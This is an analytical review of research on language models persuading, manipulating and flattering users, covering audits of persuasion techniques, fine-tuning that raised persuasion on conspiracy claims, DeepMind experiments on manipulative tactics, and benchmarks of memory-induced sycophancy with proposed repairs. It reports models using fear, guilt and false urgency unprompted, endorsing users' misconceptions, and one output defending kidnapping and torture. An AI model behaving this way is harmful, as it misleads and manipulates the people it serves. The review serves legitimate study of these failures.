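The figure of 7,654 out of 7,657 is less alarming given how broadly the judge's prompt defines persuasion. In one of the prompt's worked examples, an assistant explains that nicotine patches deliver a lower dose of nicotine without the harmful chemicals in cigarettes, and the correct label is logical appeal. In another, the number of deaths from smoking counts as evidence-based persuasion. By this standard, much of a pharmacist's leaflet would count as persuasion, and an assistant could avoid the label only by giving no reasons.

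The coding is defensible because reasons change people's minds and the broad definition of persuasion includes plain advice. But it puts nearly every reply in the same category, so it can't be used to distinguish an assistant that pushes a conclusion from one that answers the question. Poungpeth and colleagues themselves caution that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive.

The percentages for individual techniques are also rough. The judge could name up to three techniques per reply. On a small set of replies that two people also labeled, only about 58% of the techniques the judge named matched one that at least one of them had marked.

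A simpler weakness of the comparison with people is that longer texts have more room for persuasion techniques. Assistants tend to write long, structured replies, while a popular Reddit comment may be one line or a joke. The gap between 63.4% and nearly 100% therefore doesn't show that people are less inclined to persuade.

The difference between the two prompts is a better guide. When the prompt told the models to persuade, framing became 18.4 percentage points more common and logical appeal rose to 77.4%. Reflective thinking, a label for questions that encourage users to think something through for themselves, fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%. Models gave reasons under both prompts, so an evaluator looking for unrequested persuasion might learn more from whether a reply leaves the decision open than from whether it contains an argument.

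The two prompts differed in other ways, however. The persuasive one also cast the model as an expert in simplifying complex information. The other showed the model a transcript and asked it to write the next response from "AI". Users don't normally talk to an assistant this way, and a model's imitation of an AI may be more or less persuasive than its own replies.

### Topic, style and the individual user

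The models adapted their techniques to the topic. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall, and logical appeal appeared in 82.0% of replies in the forum for simple explanations. The user's style of reply made much less difference, with a few exceptions. Logical appeal remained the most common technique whether the user argued, vented or asked for facts, but the models paid compliments 16.4 points more often when users told personal stories and cited evidence 11.8 points more often when users asked factual questions.

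The models may still tailor their arguments in ways the audit could have missed. A style of reply only describes how someone talks in one conversation, and Ruth could vent on Monday and ask for figures on Tuesday. The simulated users also had no stored history for the models to use. And the categories are too broad to capture most tailoring. A judge could label both the passage about Ruth's father and the statistics for Daniel as logical appeals, and the audit would record no difference between the two answers.

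The models also differed in the appeals they used, which is a reason to keep the model fixed when comparing users. Qwen3 used positive emotional appeals 11.1 points more than average, and Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9.2 points more.

### Taking the instruction out of a persuasion test

A narrower test is whether a model argues for a particular claim that the user doubts. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), which counts attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed. The evaluation instructs a model to convince a simulated user of a claim, and another model judges whether its replies try to do so. Many models argued even for incitement and radicalisation, but they had been instructed to persuade, so this result is about misuse.

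In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) removed the original system prompt's instruction to persuade as if the model's life depended on it. Their version, UnPromptedAPE, keeps the 600 claims and the doubting user. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, before and after fine-tuning it (training it further) on arguments about harmless topics.

| Type of claim | Attempts before fine-tuning | Attempts after fine-tuning |
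|---|---|---|
| Harmless fact | 91% | Above 91% |
| Controversial | 78% | 77% |
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% |

The test helps separate persuasion from sycophancy. The user begins by rejecting the claim, so a model that argues for it can't simply be agreeing.

Even before fine-tuning, the model often tried to persuade, and some of these attempts are welcome. If someone doubts a fact, an assistant should usually explain why it is true, so the 91% in the first row isn't worrying. The 78% for controversial claims is harder to interpret because the judge may have counted some balanced replies as attempts to persuade. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the unmodified model responds to a user's view on abortion with considerations from both sides. The researchers did not check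 the judge's labels against human ones. The change between the columns is therefore more informative than the level in either.

Before trying fine-tuning, Chang and colleagues tried steering, which finds a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with a trait and adds that pattern while the model writes. They steered the model towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. The model displayed the traits, but how often it tried to persuade barely changed. When they steered single layers of the network, the clearest increase was for the hallucinating persona, from 24% to 28% on conspiracy claims. Attempts in most other categories fell slightly. Steering every layer at once gave similarly mixed results.

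These may have been the wrong traits, since a model can sound wicked or flattering without arguing for anything. But Chang and colleagues also extracted a pattern from examples of persuasion itself, and that had little effect either. They had only 36 pairs of examples, perhaps too few to isolate the behaviour. Another possibility is that a constant push on the model's activity changes its tone more easily than whether it takes a side. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

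### What fine-tuning changed

The training material came from 1,294 arguments about 56 uncontentious claims, which other researchers had collected to study persuasiveness. Chang and colleagues removed the 280 arguments that used deception, so the model was trained only on factual arguments about benign subjects. Even so, its attempts to persuade on conspiracy claims more than doubled.

The printed examples suggest that the fine-tuned model learned to take sides. When asked about juice, the unmodified model describes the choice between fresh and bottled as a matter of taste and convenience, while the fine-tuned model's output asserts that fresh juice is far better. The same habit becomes dangerous on other subjects. One of the fine-tuned model's replies states that kidnapping and torture might sometimes be necessary to prevent greater harm.

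Fine-tuning on deliberately malicious replies had a stronger effect. Persuasion attempts rose from 23% to 70% on conspiracy claims and from 0% to 82% on plainly harmful ones, but fell from 91% to 6% on harmless facts. This is less surprising than the result with benign arguments, because the training data was harmful.

UnPromptedAPE counts only arguments in favour of a claim. If a user doubts a conspiracy theory and the model gives them more reasons to doubt it, the model has tried to persuade but scores zero. This doesn't undermine the rise on conspiracy claims, which consists of arguments in favour of them. But it could explain why controversial claims stayed at 77%, since the fine-tuned model may have argued against them more often.

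The greater limitation is that the result comes from one model with about seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on one persuasion dataset. Leading assistants are far larger and go through much more safety training. The experiment shows that training a model on harmless persuasion can lead it to persuade on harmful subjects too, but gives little idea of how often this happens. A developer could plausibly train a shopping assistant on such material, and training on user feedback could encourage persuasion less directly.

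### Manipulative tactics without an order to manipulate

A model might also be asked to persuade but choose tactics that nobody requested. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, is by far the largest study of this with human participants. It includes nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

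Participants stated a view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and stated their view again. Some learned from a conversation with Gemini 3 Pro and others from a set of cards that favoured one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Under "explicit steering", they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent information.

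An LLM judge looked for eight tactics in the public policy conversations:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- blaming or maligning an outside group
- casting doubt on people's surroundings, such as the news media
- casting doubt on their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

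*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's public summary, contrasts a test in which the researchers told the model to be manipulative with one in which they didn't, but they told it to persuade in both. The 8.8% is therefore evidence that a model told to persuade sometimes uses manipulative tactics without being told to. It doesn't measure how often an assistant tries to persuade when nobody has asked it to.

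Akbulut and colleagues came closer to testing unrequested persuasion in a smaller part of the study, which used simulated participants. In one version, they instructed the model only to help the participant reach a decision. The judge found a manipulative tactic in 1.9% of those replies, compared with 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 64.5% under explicit steering. Both steered rates were more than twice as high as with real people, so the 1.9% may be too high as well.

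Some of that 1.9% could also be error by the judge. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a set of difficult ones it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. Experts agreed with the judge slightly more than with those raters, so even people find these tactics hard to recognise.

Even so, the result differs widely from the Reddit audit's. Models that nobody had told to persuade used a persuasion technique in nearly all their replies by one count, and a manipulative tactic in about one in fifty by the other. The models and subjects differed, but most of the gap must come from the definitions, since the list of persuasion techniques includes giving a reason, while the first item on the list of manipulative tactics is appeals to fear.

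The stricter list would miss much of what matters in Ruth's case. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as exaggerating a real danger or inventing one. Ruth's father really died of a heart attack at 51, so an assistant could dwell on his death without meeting that definition. The passage about her children might count as an appeal to guilt, but only if it implied that she would wrong them by refusing the drug.

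### Attempts and effects

Akbulut and colleagues measured efficacy as well as propensity. The most intuitive outcome is how many people switched sides, among those who initially opposed the side that the model or the cards favoured.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

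On public policy, replies contained manipulative tactics more than three times as often when the model was ordered to manipulate, but the difference in outcome (46% versus 49%) was not statistically significant. Both versions of the model were more persuasive than the cards, so most of the persuasive effect seems to have come from something the two versions shared, such as the hidden goal or the conversation itself.

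Telling the model to manipulate people sometimes worked. In the health experiments, it raised the share of people who switched, from 41% to 55%. In finance, it raised the share who moved much further towards an investment they already preferred, from 42% to 49%. The judge didn't count tactics in these two domains, so it is unclear which ones the model used. The health cards were also unusually effective, possibly because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

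People changed their views less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on institutions. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, because a model may resort to fear when someone is already resisting it. Indian participants differed from British and American ones on most outcomes, so a rate from one country is a poor guide to the rate in another.

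Other experiments have let people talk to a model with no persuasive goal. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes spoken conversations in which only some of the models were instructed to argue a position. Compared with a control group, the instructed models moved opinions by 0.96 points in one direction or 0.38 in the other, and the uninstructed model moved them by 0.37. This is evidence of influence, but it doesn't establish that the uninstructed model was trying to persuade anyone, since the choice of facts alone can favor one side.

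A smaller experiment found no such effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and others with a control chatbot. Their judgements changed only after they talked to the instructed chatbot. But with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a shift as small as the one in the spoken conversations.

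It isn't necessarily bad for a model to influence people without being told to, because people should change their minds when they learn something. *DeliberationBench* (2026) therefore compares opinion changes after talking to a model with those in deliberative polls, where people discuss a policy together after receiving balanced information. The models ran as supplied except for a system prompt telling them not to reveal their name or maker. This design is a good template for measuring unrequested influence, and adding each participant's user history would make it a test of tailoring.

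Deliberate attempts to persuade can also have very little effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot secretly instructed to argue about universal basic income moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks, a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

### Tests of frontier models

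Most evidence on the strongest models covers what they do when asked to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (February 2026) repeated the instructed evaluation on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. Developers can evidently train models to refuse such requests. But refusing to recruit extremists is very different from leaving a patient to make up her own mind, so a good score on this evaluation is weak evidence that a model will avoid unrequested persuasion when giving ordinary advice.

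Zaman, Nordby and Heiding looked for manipulation across a wider range of situations in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026). They scored 13,590 scenarios across six models and six environments, including inbox sorting. The system prompts ranged from banning manipulation to openly permitting it. They found no stable tendency to manipulate in any model across environments.

The causes of manipulation also varied. Models misrepresented future actions more when they gained from it and when the user was permissive, while their distortion of facts depended mostly on how difficult it was. These environments gave models a reason to manipulate, which a question about statins normally doesn't. An experiment on tailoring therefore needs its own baseline, because a low rate of manipulation in a negotiation or an inbox doesn't establish the rate in medical advice.

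Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because scores appeared to have reached the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated. This test, too, measured persuasion that the model was instructed to attempt. A separate automated audit examines the model's behaviour more broadly, including whether it misleads users. Ruth's answer could pass a check for misleading statements because everything in it is true.

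## Which part of a memory system makes an assistant agree more?

MIT researchers tested models on two weeks of real users' conversations and found that a condensed user profile in the model's memory increased agreement the most, according to MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. Software produces such a profile in several steps, and an error in any of them could make an assistant agree with something it should correct.

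Suppose a user, Owen, tells his assistant that garlic lowers cholesterol as well as a statin does. The assistant disagrees and explains why, and Owen changes the subject. A month later he asks which treatments for high cholesterol work best, without mentioning garlic, and the assistant recommends garlic. The system may have written a bad note after the first conversation, it may have retrieved the wrong notes for the new question, or the model may have received the right notes and still agreed with Owen. Researchers call the outcome memory-induced sycophancy, meaning sycophancy that appears or grows when a model receives stored information about the user. Several benchmarks from 2026 help identify which of these failures occurred.

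### Extraction can keep the claim and lose the correction

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) introduced MIST, a benchmark built from 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas. For each science question, a language model picked a plausible wrong answer and invented a misconception that would lead to it. For each dilemma, it invented a principle that would justify the immoral choice. Two models then simulated a conversation in which a user put the mistaken idea to an assistant.

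The researchers asked five models the original questions with no context, after the full conversation, and with notes that a commercial memory system (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from the conversation. To calculate the sycophancy rate, they took the questions that each model answered correctly with no context and measured how often it switched to the user's wrong answer.

On the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched its answer in 5.7% of cases after the full conversation, compared with 41.2% with Mem0's notes, 34.3% with MemOS's and 18.1% with Zep's. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. A user's values are more relevant to a moral question, and a model might read a note about Owen's principles as a guide to the answer he wants. But the dilemmas came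 from a collection that excluded controversial norms, so the switched answers still went against a broad consensus.

The full conversation did little harm even though it contained the same mistaken idea, so the notes must have lost or changed something. Mem0 works mainly from what the user says. On the moral dilemmas, it returned an average of 1.3 notes per conversation, about 35 words in total. It might record that Owen considers garlic as good as a statin but drop the explanation of why it isn't.

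Bensal and colleagues checked this by varying how the two speakers behaved. These are the sycophancy rates on the moral dilemmas:

| User | Assistant | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Ordinary helpful manner | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Mistaken | Supports the user | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Mistaken | Pushes back | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
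| Mistaken, then admits it | Pushes back | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

When the assistant had pushed back instead of supporting the user, Zep's rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, which suggests its notes keep some of what the assistant said. Mem0's rate barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. When users admitted their mistake, all three systems fell below 7%, presumably because the correction now came from the user and so was saved in the notes. With a system like Mem0, the assistant's explanation would help Owen later only if he had admitted to the assistant that he was wrong.

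In a fifth pattern, the user was right and the assistant agreed. Models that had first answered wrongly switched to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of moral cases and 38% to 43% of science cases. The moral figures come from few questions, because models rarely got the dilemmas wrong initially. Still, the models seem to follow the user's recorded view whether it is right or wrong.

Lost corrections can't explain all of the added agreement. When the assistant had supported the user, there was little correction to lose, yet Mem0 still raised the rate from 15.5% to 43.7%. Part of the remaining gap may come from how the software introduces the text. In a separate experiment on the dilemmas, the full conversation produced a rate of 12.6% with a minimal introduction and 21.4% when the researchers presented it as memories. Extracted notes produced higher rates in both formats, at 27.7% and 31.2%.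 Shortening alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since prose summaries, whatever their length, produced roughly half as much sycophancy as the notes.

### Retrieval brings back too much, or the wrong half

Extraction happens once, but the system selects notes to show the model for every new question. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when that selection is poor. It uses 1,700 questions written for 20 users, based on long dialogues from an existing collection, to test for three faults. Irrelevance means bringing personal details into an answer that doesn't need them. Sycophancy means giving way to the user's beliefs, values or false recollections. Repetition means reusing the same details until answers to different questions look alike.

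Hu and colleagues tested six models without memory and with each of four kinds of memory, for 30 configurations in total. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. That score combines all three faults, so the separate results are more useful here. On questions containing a factual error, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the error fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it. When users asked about events that had never come up, its score fell from 68 to between 22 and 27.

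The memory systems often retrieved notes that had nothing to do with the question. For example, one test user talks about cooking and kitchen tools, and asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. The systems should return nothing in such cases, but they tended to return the nearest matches, however remote. On questions like this, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 without memory and 48 with Mem0. Notes on a related subject can mislead too, because a similarity in meaning, which the software uses to match texts, doesn't show whether a note should affect the answer.

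Hu and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. Retrieved memories received more than twice as much attention per word as the question. This fits the idea that memories crowd out the question, but the evidence is indirect because a passage can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer. The scores with and without memory are stronger evidence that the memories affected the answers.

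Creative tasks show a similar effect. In an earlier version of *Recalling Too Well*, 87% to 91% of creative outputs matched an irrelevant preference the user had once expressed, compared with 47% to 55% when the model had the chat history instead.

Retrieval can also return the user's opinion without the evidence against it. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes questions on which a stored preference conflicts with stored facts. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, the memory system LightMem retrieved only the preference in 89% of these cases, and the model got none of them right. For Owen, this would be like retrieving his remark about garlic but not the cholesterol results he had pasted into an earlier chat.

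### Models often side with the user even with good notes

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the last step alone, without extraction or retrieval. They put a list of memories, ten on average, directly into the system prompt and asked a question that called for an objective answer. An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or more counted as failures.

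They found three common kinds of sycophantic failure. In belief agreement, the memories contain an opinion and the model endorses it, as when Owen's list records his view of garlic. In identity validation, the user asks a question that lets the model confirm how he sees himself, perhaps as someone whose body heals without drugs. In deference to expertise, the model gives way because the user claims to be an expert, as it might if Owen's list described him as a trained herbalist. The average failure rates were almost the same, at 92.4%, 94.9% and 92.0% respectively.

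Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models, all now at least about a year old. They ran each question three times and counted a failure if any of the three answers failed. The table shows half of the models, with the failure rate on a single try for comparison. Leakage means that a memory from one part of the user's life distorted an answer about another.

| Model | Sycophancy, one try | Sycophancy, any of three | Leakage, any of three | Failed to use a helpful memory |
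|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 59% | 4% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 82% | 17.5% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.5% | 83.5% | 40% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 69.5% | 88% | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76% | 87.5% | 18% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 82% | 97% | 49.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.5% | 100% | 59.5% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 96% | 100% | 91% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 99% | 100% | 86% | 5% |

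GPT-4o rarely let memories leak into unrelated answers, but it also failed to use a helpful memory about half the time (last column), so it may have used memories less overall. Claude Opus 4.5 had a similarly low leakage rate and used nearly every helpful memory, which suggests that a model can avoid leakage without ignoring its memories. No model combined such frequent use of helpful memories with a low rate of sycophancy.

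MemSyco-Bench takes in the whole process, and Xiang and colleagues designed its five tasks around what a model should do with a memory:

| Task | Example | Correct use of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Objective fact judgement | The user likes a city; the question is which city is the capital | Disregard it |
| Contextual scope control | The user prefers concise writing; a team report needs detail | Keep it within its scope |
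| Memory–evidence conflict | The user has a favourite laptop; another has better specifications | Follow the evidence |
| Valid memory selection | The user's preference has changed | Use the current version |
| Personalised memory use | The user wants a recommendation | Use it |

On the factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave sycophantic answers 18.7% of the time without memory and between 32.0% and 42.7% of the time with the seven memory systems. With the full past dialogue, the rate was 32.7%, about as high as with the better memory systems. This differs from MIST, where the full conversation did little harm. One possible reason is that Xiang and colleagues planted familiar habits and preferences in their dialogues, which an assistant would have had little reason to correct. Faulty extraction is therefore a large part of the problem when the dialogue contains a correction, but an accurate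 record can also mislead a model.

Xiang and colleagues found that 61% to 62% of the errors Qwen3-8B made with three of the systems came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. When Mem0 retrieved both the evidence and a conflicting preference, the model answered correctly 36% of the time. It answered correctly 70% of the time when Mem0 retrieved only the evidence, but this happened in only 3% of cases. When a preference had changed, the model was right in 53% of cases if it saw only the current preference and in 26% if it also saw the old one.

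Stronger models are much better at this step, but they can't recover information that the memory system lost. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol. With a simple system that looks up old messages, it answered 99.7% of the conflict questions correctly, compared with 17.0% for Qwen3-8B. But its average score over all five tasks fell from 85.4% with that system to 46.9% with LightMem.

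### Accurate memories can mislead too

Deleting false notes would not fully solve the problem, because accurate memories can also lead a model to wrong answers. Ning and colleagues selected cases from three benchmarks in which every retrieved memory was accurate and relevant, then asked each question with and without the memories. Accuracy was 96.0% without the memories and 77.3% with them. Of the answers that were right without memory, 19.4% became wrong with it, and all of these moved in the direction of the memory.

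Pairing the answers separates the effect of the memory from the difficulty of the question, because a model that can't answer at all isn't counted in the 19.4%. But the test may be small, since 14 reversals among 72 correct answers would produce the same percentages. Ning and colleagues also drew the cases from benchmarks meant to expose this kind of weakness, including MemSyco-Bench, which several of them helped build.

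Their example of a harmless note is that the user is a cardiologist. This should make an explanation of new treatment guidelines more technical, but it shouldn't determine which of two treatments a patient gets when the patient's own results favour one and the cardiologist prefers the other. The note is true in both cases, so a filter that checks only for accuracy would let it through. The notes about Ruth's father and children are also accurate, and nobody would want to delete them.

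### Where the 61.7% figure comes from

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that personalisation reduced 13 models' resistance to sycophancy by 61.7% on average. Each user in the paper's test, PRISK, has a profile with ten attributes, such as age, job, health and preferences, and a set of invented past conversations. The models answered with the profile, with retrieved conversations, with both and with neither.

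Some of the conversations were bait, which covered a subject close to the question but contained nothing that would help answer it. Some sycophancy cases used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and included only users who were clearly at fault. Others asked factual questions on which the model should stay neutral. An LLM judge compared each personalised answer with a general one and scored from 1 to 5 how far it had drifted towards the user's preferences.

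Wang and colleagues report an average deterioration of 61.7% for sycophancy. This doesn't mean that 61.7% of answers were sycophantic, or that the models made 61.7% more false statements. The scoring also favours the answers written without user information, because a model can't easily shift its answers towards preferences it doesn't know. A modest change in the personalised answers can therefore look like a large percentage fall.

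Tone could add to the figure if the PRISK judge sometimes counted sympathy as agreement. The figure would then overstate the shift in what models advised. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), seven of nine models used significantly more validating language in personalised answers to posts from the same kind of forum. But as the title indicates, the effect on the models' independence of judgement depended on their role.

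### How the cases inflate the rates

All of these benchmarks rely on constructed cases, but the researchers built them in different ways.

| Benchmark | Source of the memories | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
| MIST | Extracted from an acted conversation about one misconception | Neutral, on the same subject |
| PersistBench | An automated search for memories that make models fail | Meant to be neutral, chosen in the same search |
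| OP-Bench | Long dialogues from an existing collection | Sycophancy questions often contain a false or exaggerated claim |
| MemSyco-Bench | Habits, facts and preferences planted in simulated dialogues | Neutral, with a wrong answer that the memory favours |
| PRISK | Invented conversations close to the subject | Reddit posts, and questions that don't need personal context |

Leading questions account for only part of the effect. Without memory, the four models in OP-Bench's main results scored 81 to 92 out of 100 for resisting factual errors, so leading questions alone lowered their scores by at most 19 points. With memory, they scored 38 to 62. But OP-Bench has no neutral version of the same questions, so we can't tell from its results whether memory would do as much harm without leading questions. MemSyco-Bench's factual questions are neutral, and on these, memory systems raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's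 sycophancy rate by 13 to 24 points. That effect is smaller than in OP-Bench, although the models and the scoring differ.

The selection of cases probably inflates PersistBench's rates more. A language model wrote pairs of memories and questions, and a search algorithm kept developing the pairs that made three target models fail. The researchers then kept the pairs that also made other models fail, and people removed the unnatural ones. The median failure rate of 97.8% therefore shows how models handle hard cases, and is weak evidence of how often Owen would get a sycophantic answer. Counting the worst of three tries also raises the rate, since the median for a single try is about 87%. The identity questions also seem less neutral than intended, because they prompt the model to affirm how the user sees himself.

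Control experiments show that the memories still had a large effect. When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced the memories in 50 cases with those from other cases, the rate of sycophantic failures fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. When they removed the memories, five models failed about 30% of the time on average. That figure may be too high, because the judge could still see the stored beliefs and may have marked models down for agreeing with them by coincidence.

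Bhattacharjee and colleagues spread their messages evenly across kinds of claim and kinds of pressure. The 7-point rise they found with a matching profile is far smaller than the increases in MIST's moral dilemmas or PersistBench. Their profiles described a person in general, while the other benchmarks often supplied the belief in question, so part of the gap reflects a real difference in what the models were told. But 7 points may be a better estimate of a profile's effect when nobody has picked a memory to match the question.

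The amount of stored material also matters. Mem0's notes in MIST contained little besides the misconception, while the ChatGPT accounts that Dash and colleagues collected held about 32 entries for each user who had any. Owen's remark about garlic would be diluted by other entries there, at least until he asked about cholesterol and the software searched for it.

These benchmarks also mainly score whether an answer gives in to the user or brings in personal details unnecessarily. An assistant could tell Owen to take the statin and, because he likes natural remedies, argue that the first statin came from a mould. It could pass the sycophancy tests even though it chose that argument to suit him.

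### Repairs at each step

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, and checked each against a separate test of how well the system remembers facts.

| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas | Accuracy on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Include the assistant's turns in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
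| Replace the notes with a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries worked best and didn't harm recall, which is good evidence that a memory system needn't cause this much sycophancy. But neither of the last two changes is ready for a product. To make Mem0 read the assistant's turns, the researchers labelled them as the user's, so the notes recorded the misconception and its correction as one confused opinion. The summaries had no way of updating old information and would probably accumulate contradictions over months of use. Bensal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict from the notes which answers would go wrong, but the classifiers performed too poorly to build a filter from.

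Stricter retrieval can reduce sycophancy, but it also excludes more helpful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories whose similarity to the question passed a threshold. At the strictest setting, sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the assistant had practically no memory left. When another language model chose the memories, leakage fell from 50% to 31%, but sycophancy hardly changed. A model asked to pick relevant memories would reasonably pick Owen's remark about garlic for a question about cholesterol.

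Instructions at the answering stage have mixed effects. In MemSyco-Bench, a reminder to use memory only when appropriate improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on conflicts by 31.6 points when it had the full dialogue, but reduced its accuracy on tasks that call for personalisation by 13 to 21 points in every setting. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points. Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in OP-Bench, where the methods that most reduced misuse of memories often made models worse at recalling them.

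Ning and colleagues' MemAdapter is designed to determine what each memory can be used for, in three steps after retrieval. The model first generates different tasks in which a memory might come up and writes down what the memory could and couldn't support in each. It then compares those limits with the actual question and evidence, and writes an instruction for using each memory. Finally, it drafts the answer with an internal record of what supports each part, and checks that the draft uses each memory only as instructed. Owen's note might justify a paragraph on garlic, since he will probably wonder about it, but it couldn't support the claim that garlic works.

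With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and five memory systems, MemAdapter reduced the rate of sycophantic failures on PersistBench from 76.5–82% to 51–58.5%, so more than half of the cases still failed. Much of the benefit may come from extra thinking. With simple retrieval, average accuracy on MemSyco-Bench rose from 70.4% to 84.2% when the model reflected in three ordinary steps, and to 89.9% with MemAdapter.

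With LightMem, MemAdapter raised accuracy on the three tasks where memory shouldn't decide the answer from 32.1% to 88.8%, which is hard to explain. Those tasks include the conflicts for which LightMem usually failed to retrieve the evidence, according to Xiang and colleagues. MemAdapter starts after retrieval, so it shouldn't be able to use evidence that LightMem didn't retrieve. MemAdapter can also make a model too cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on tasks that call for personalisation fell from 79.7% to 70.7% with one memory system and from 75.7% to 70.7% with another.

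## Do assistants give different users different arguments?

Sycophancy tests wouldn't detect an assistant that tells a user to take a statin but picks its arguments to suit that user. Detecting this requires examining the reasons in an answer separately from its conclusion, which few researchers have done.

### Mirroring and value-matched argument

Suppose Maya and Frank both ask an assistant whether their country should introduce a carbon tax. The assistant has stored from earlier chats that Maya volunteers at a food bank and worries about inequality, and that Frank served in the navy and thinks the country has grown weak.

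An assistant that mirrors its users agrees with each of them. It tells Maya that the tax is a good idea, and tells Frank that it would damage industry for little benefit. An assistant that uses value-matched argument recommends the tax to both but gives them different reasons. It appeals to Maya's concern for fairness by saying that the government could pay the revenue back in equal shares, which would leave many poor households better off. For Frank, who cares about national strength, it argues that the country would depend less on oil from hostile states.

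Mirroring is a form of sycophancy in which the assistant takes each user's side, and scoring which side each answer takes will reveal it. That score would miss value-matched argument, in which both users get an answer in favor of the tax but with reasons chosen to fit their values. Different reasons are a sign of value-matched argument only when the answers reach the same conclusion, since arguments for and against the tax will differ anyway.

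The technique is also called moral reframing. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs one model to persuade another by working out its core values and presenting the persuader's view as consistent with them. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) distinguishes two effects of moral framing: entrenchment, where a message that fits people's existing values and beliefs can harden their view, and persuasion, where a message they disagree with can change their view if it uses their own moral language. If Maya already favours the tax and Frank opposes it, the fairness argument may only entrench her view, while the argument about oil is an attempt to change his.

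Models can tailor their arguments to the other person on request. In one example from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a model instructed to persuade switches from arguing about abstract principles to describing what protests achieve in practice after the other person complains that protests block traffic. It is harder to establish whether assistants match arguments to a user's values when nobody has asked them to.

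### Users who state their politics

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the US, the UK and Australia. Their test, POLI-SHIFT, measures "ideological mimicry", a shift in a model's political stance towards the position that the prompt conveys. The name builds on "moral mimicry", a term from earlier work by Simmons. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes moral mimicry as adapting justifications to the perceived identity of the prompt's writer. Simmons's term therefore concerns the reasons a model gives, whereas POLI-SHIFT scores the side it takes.

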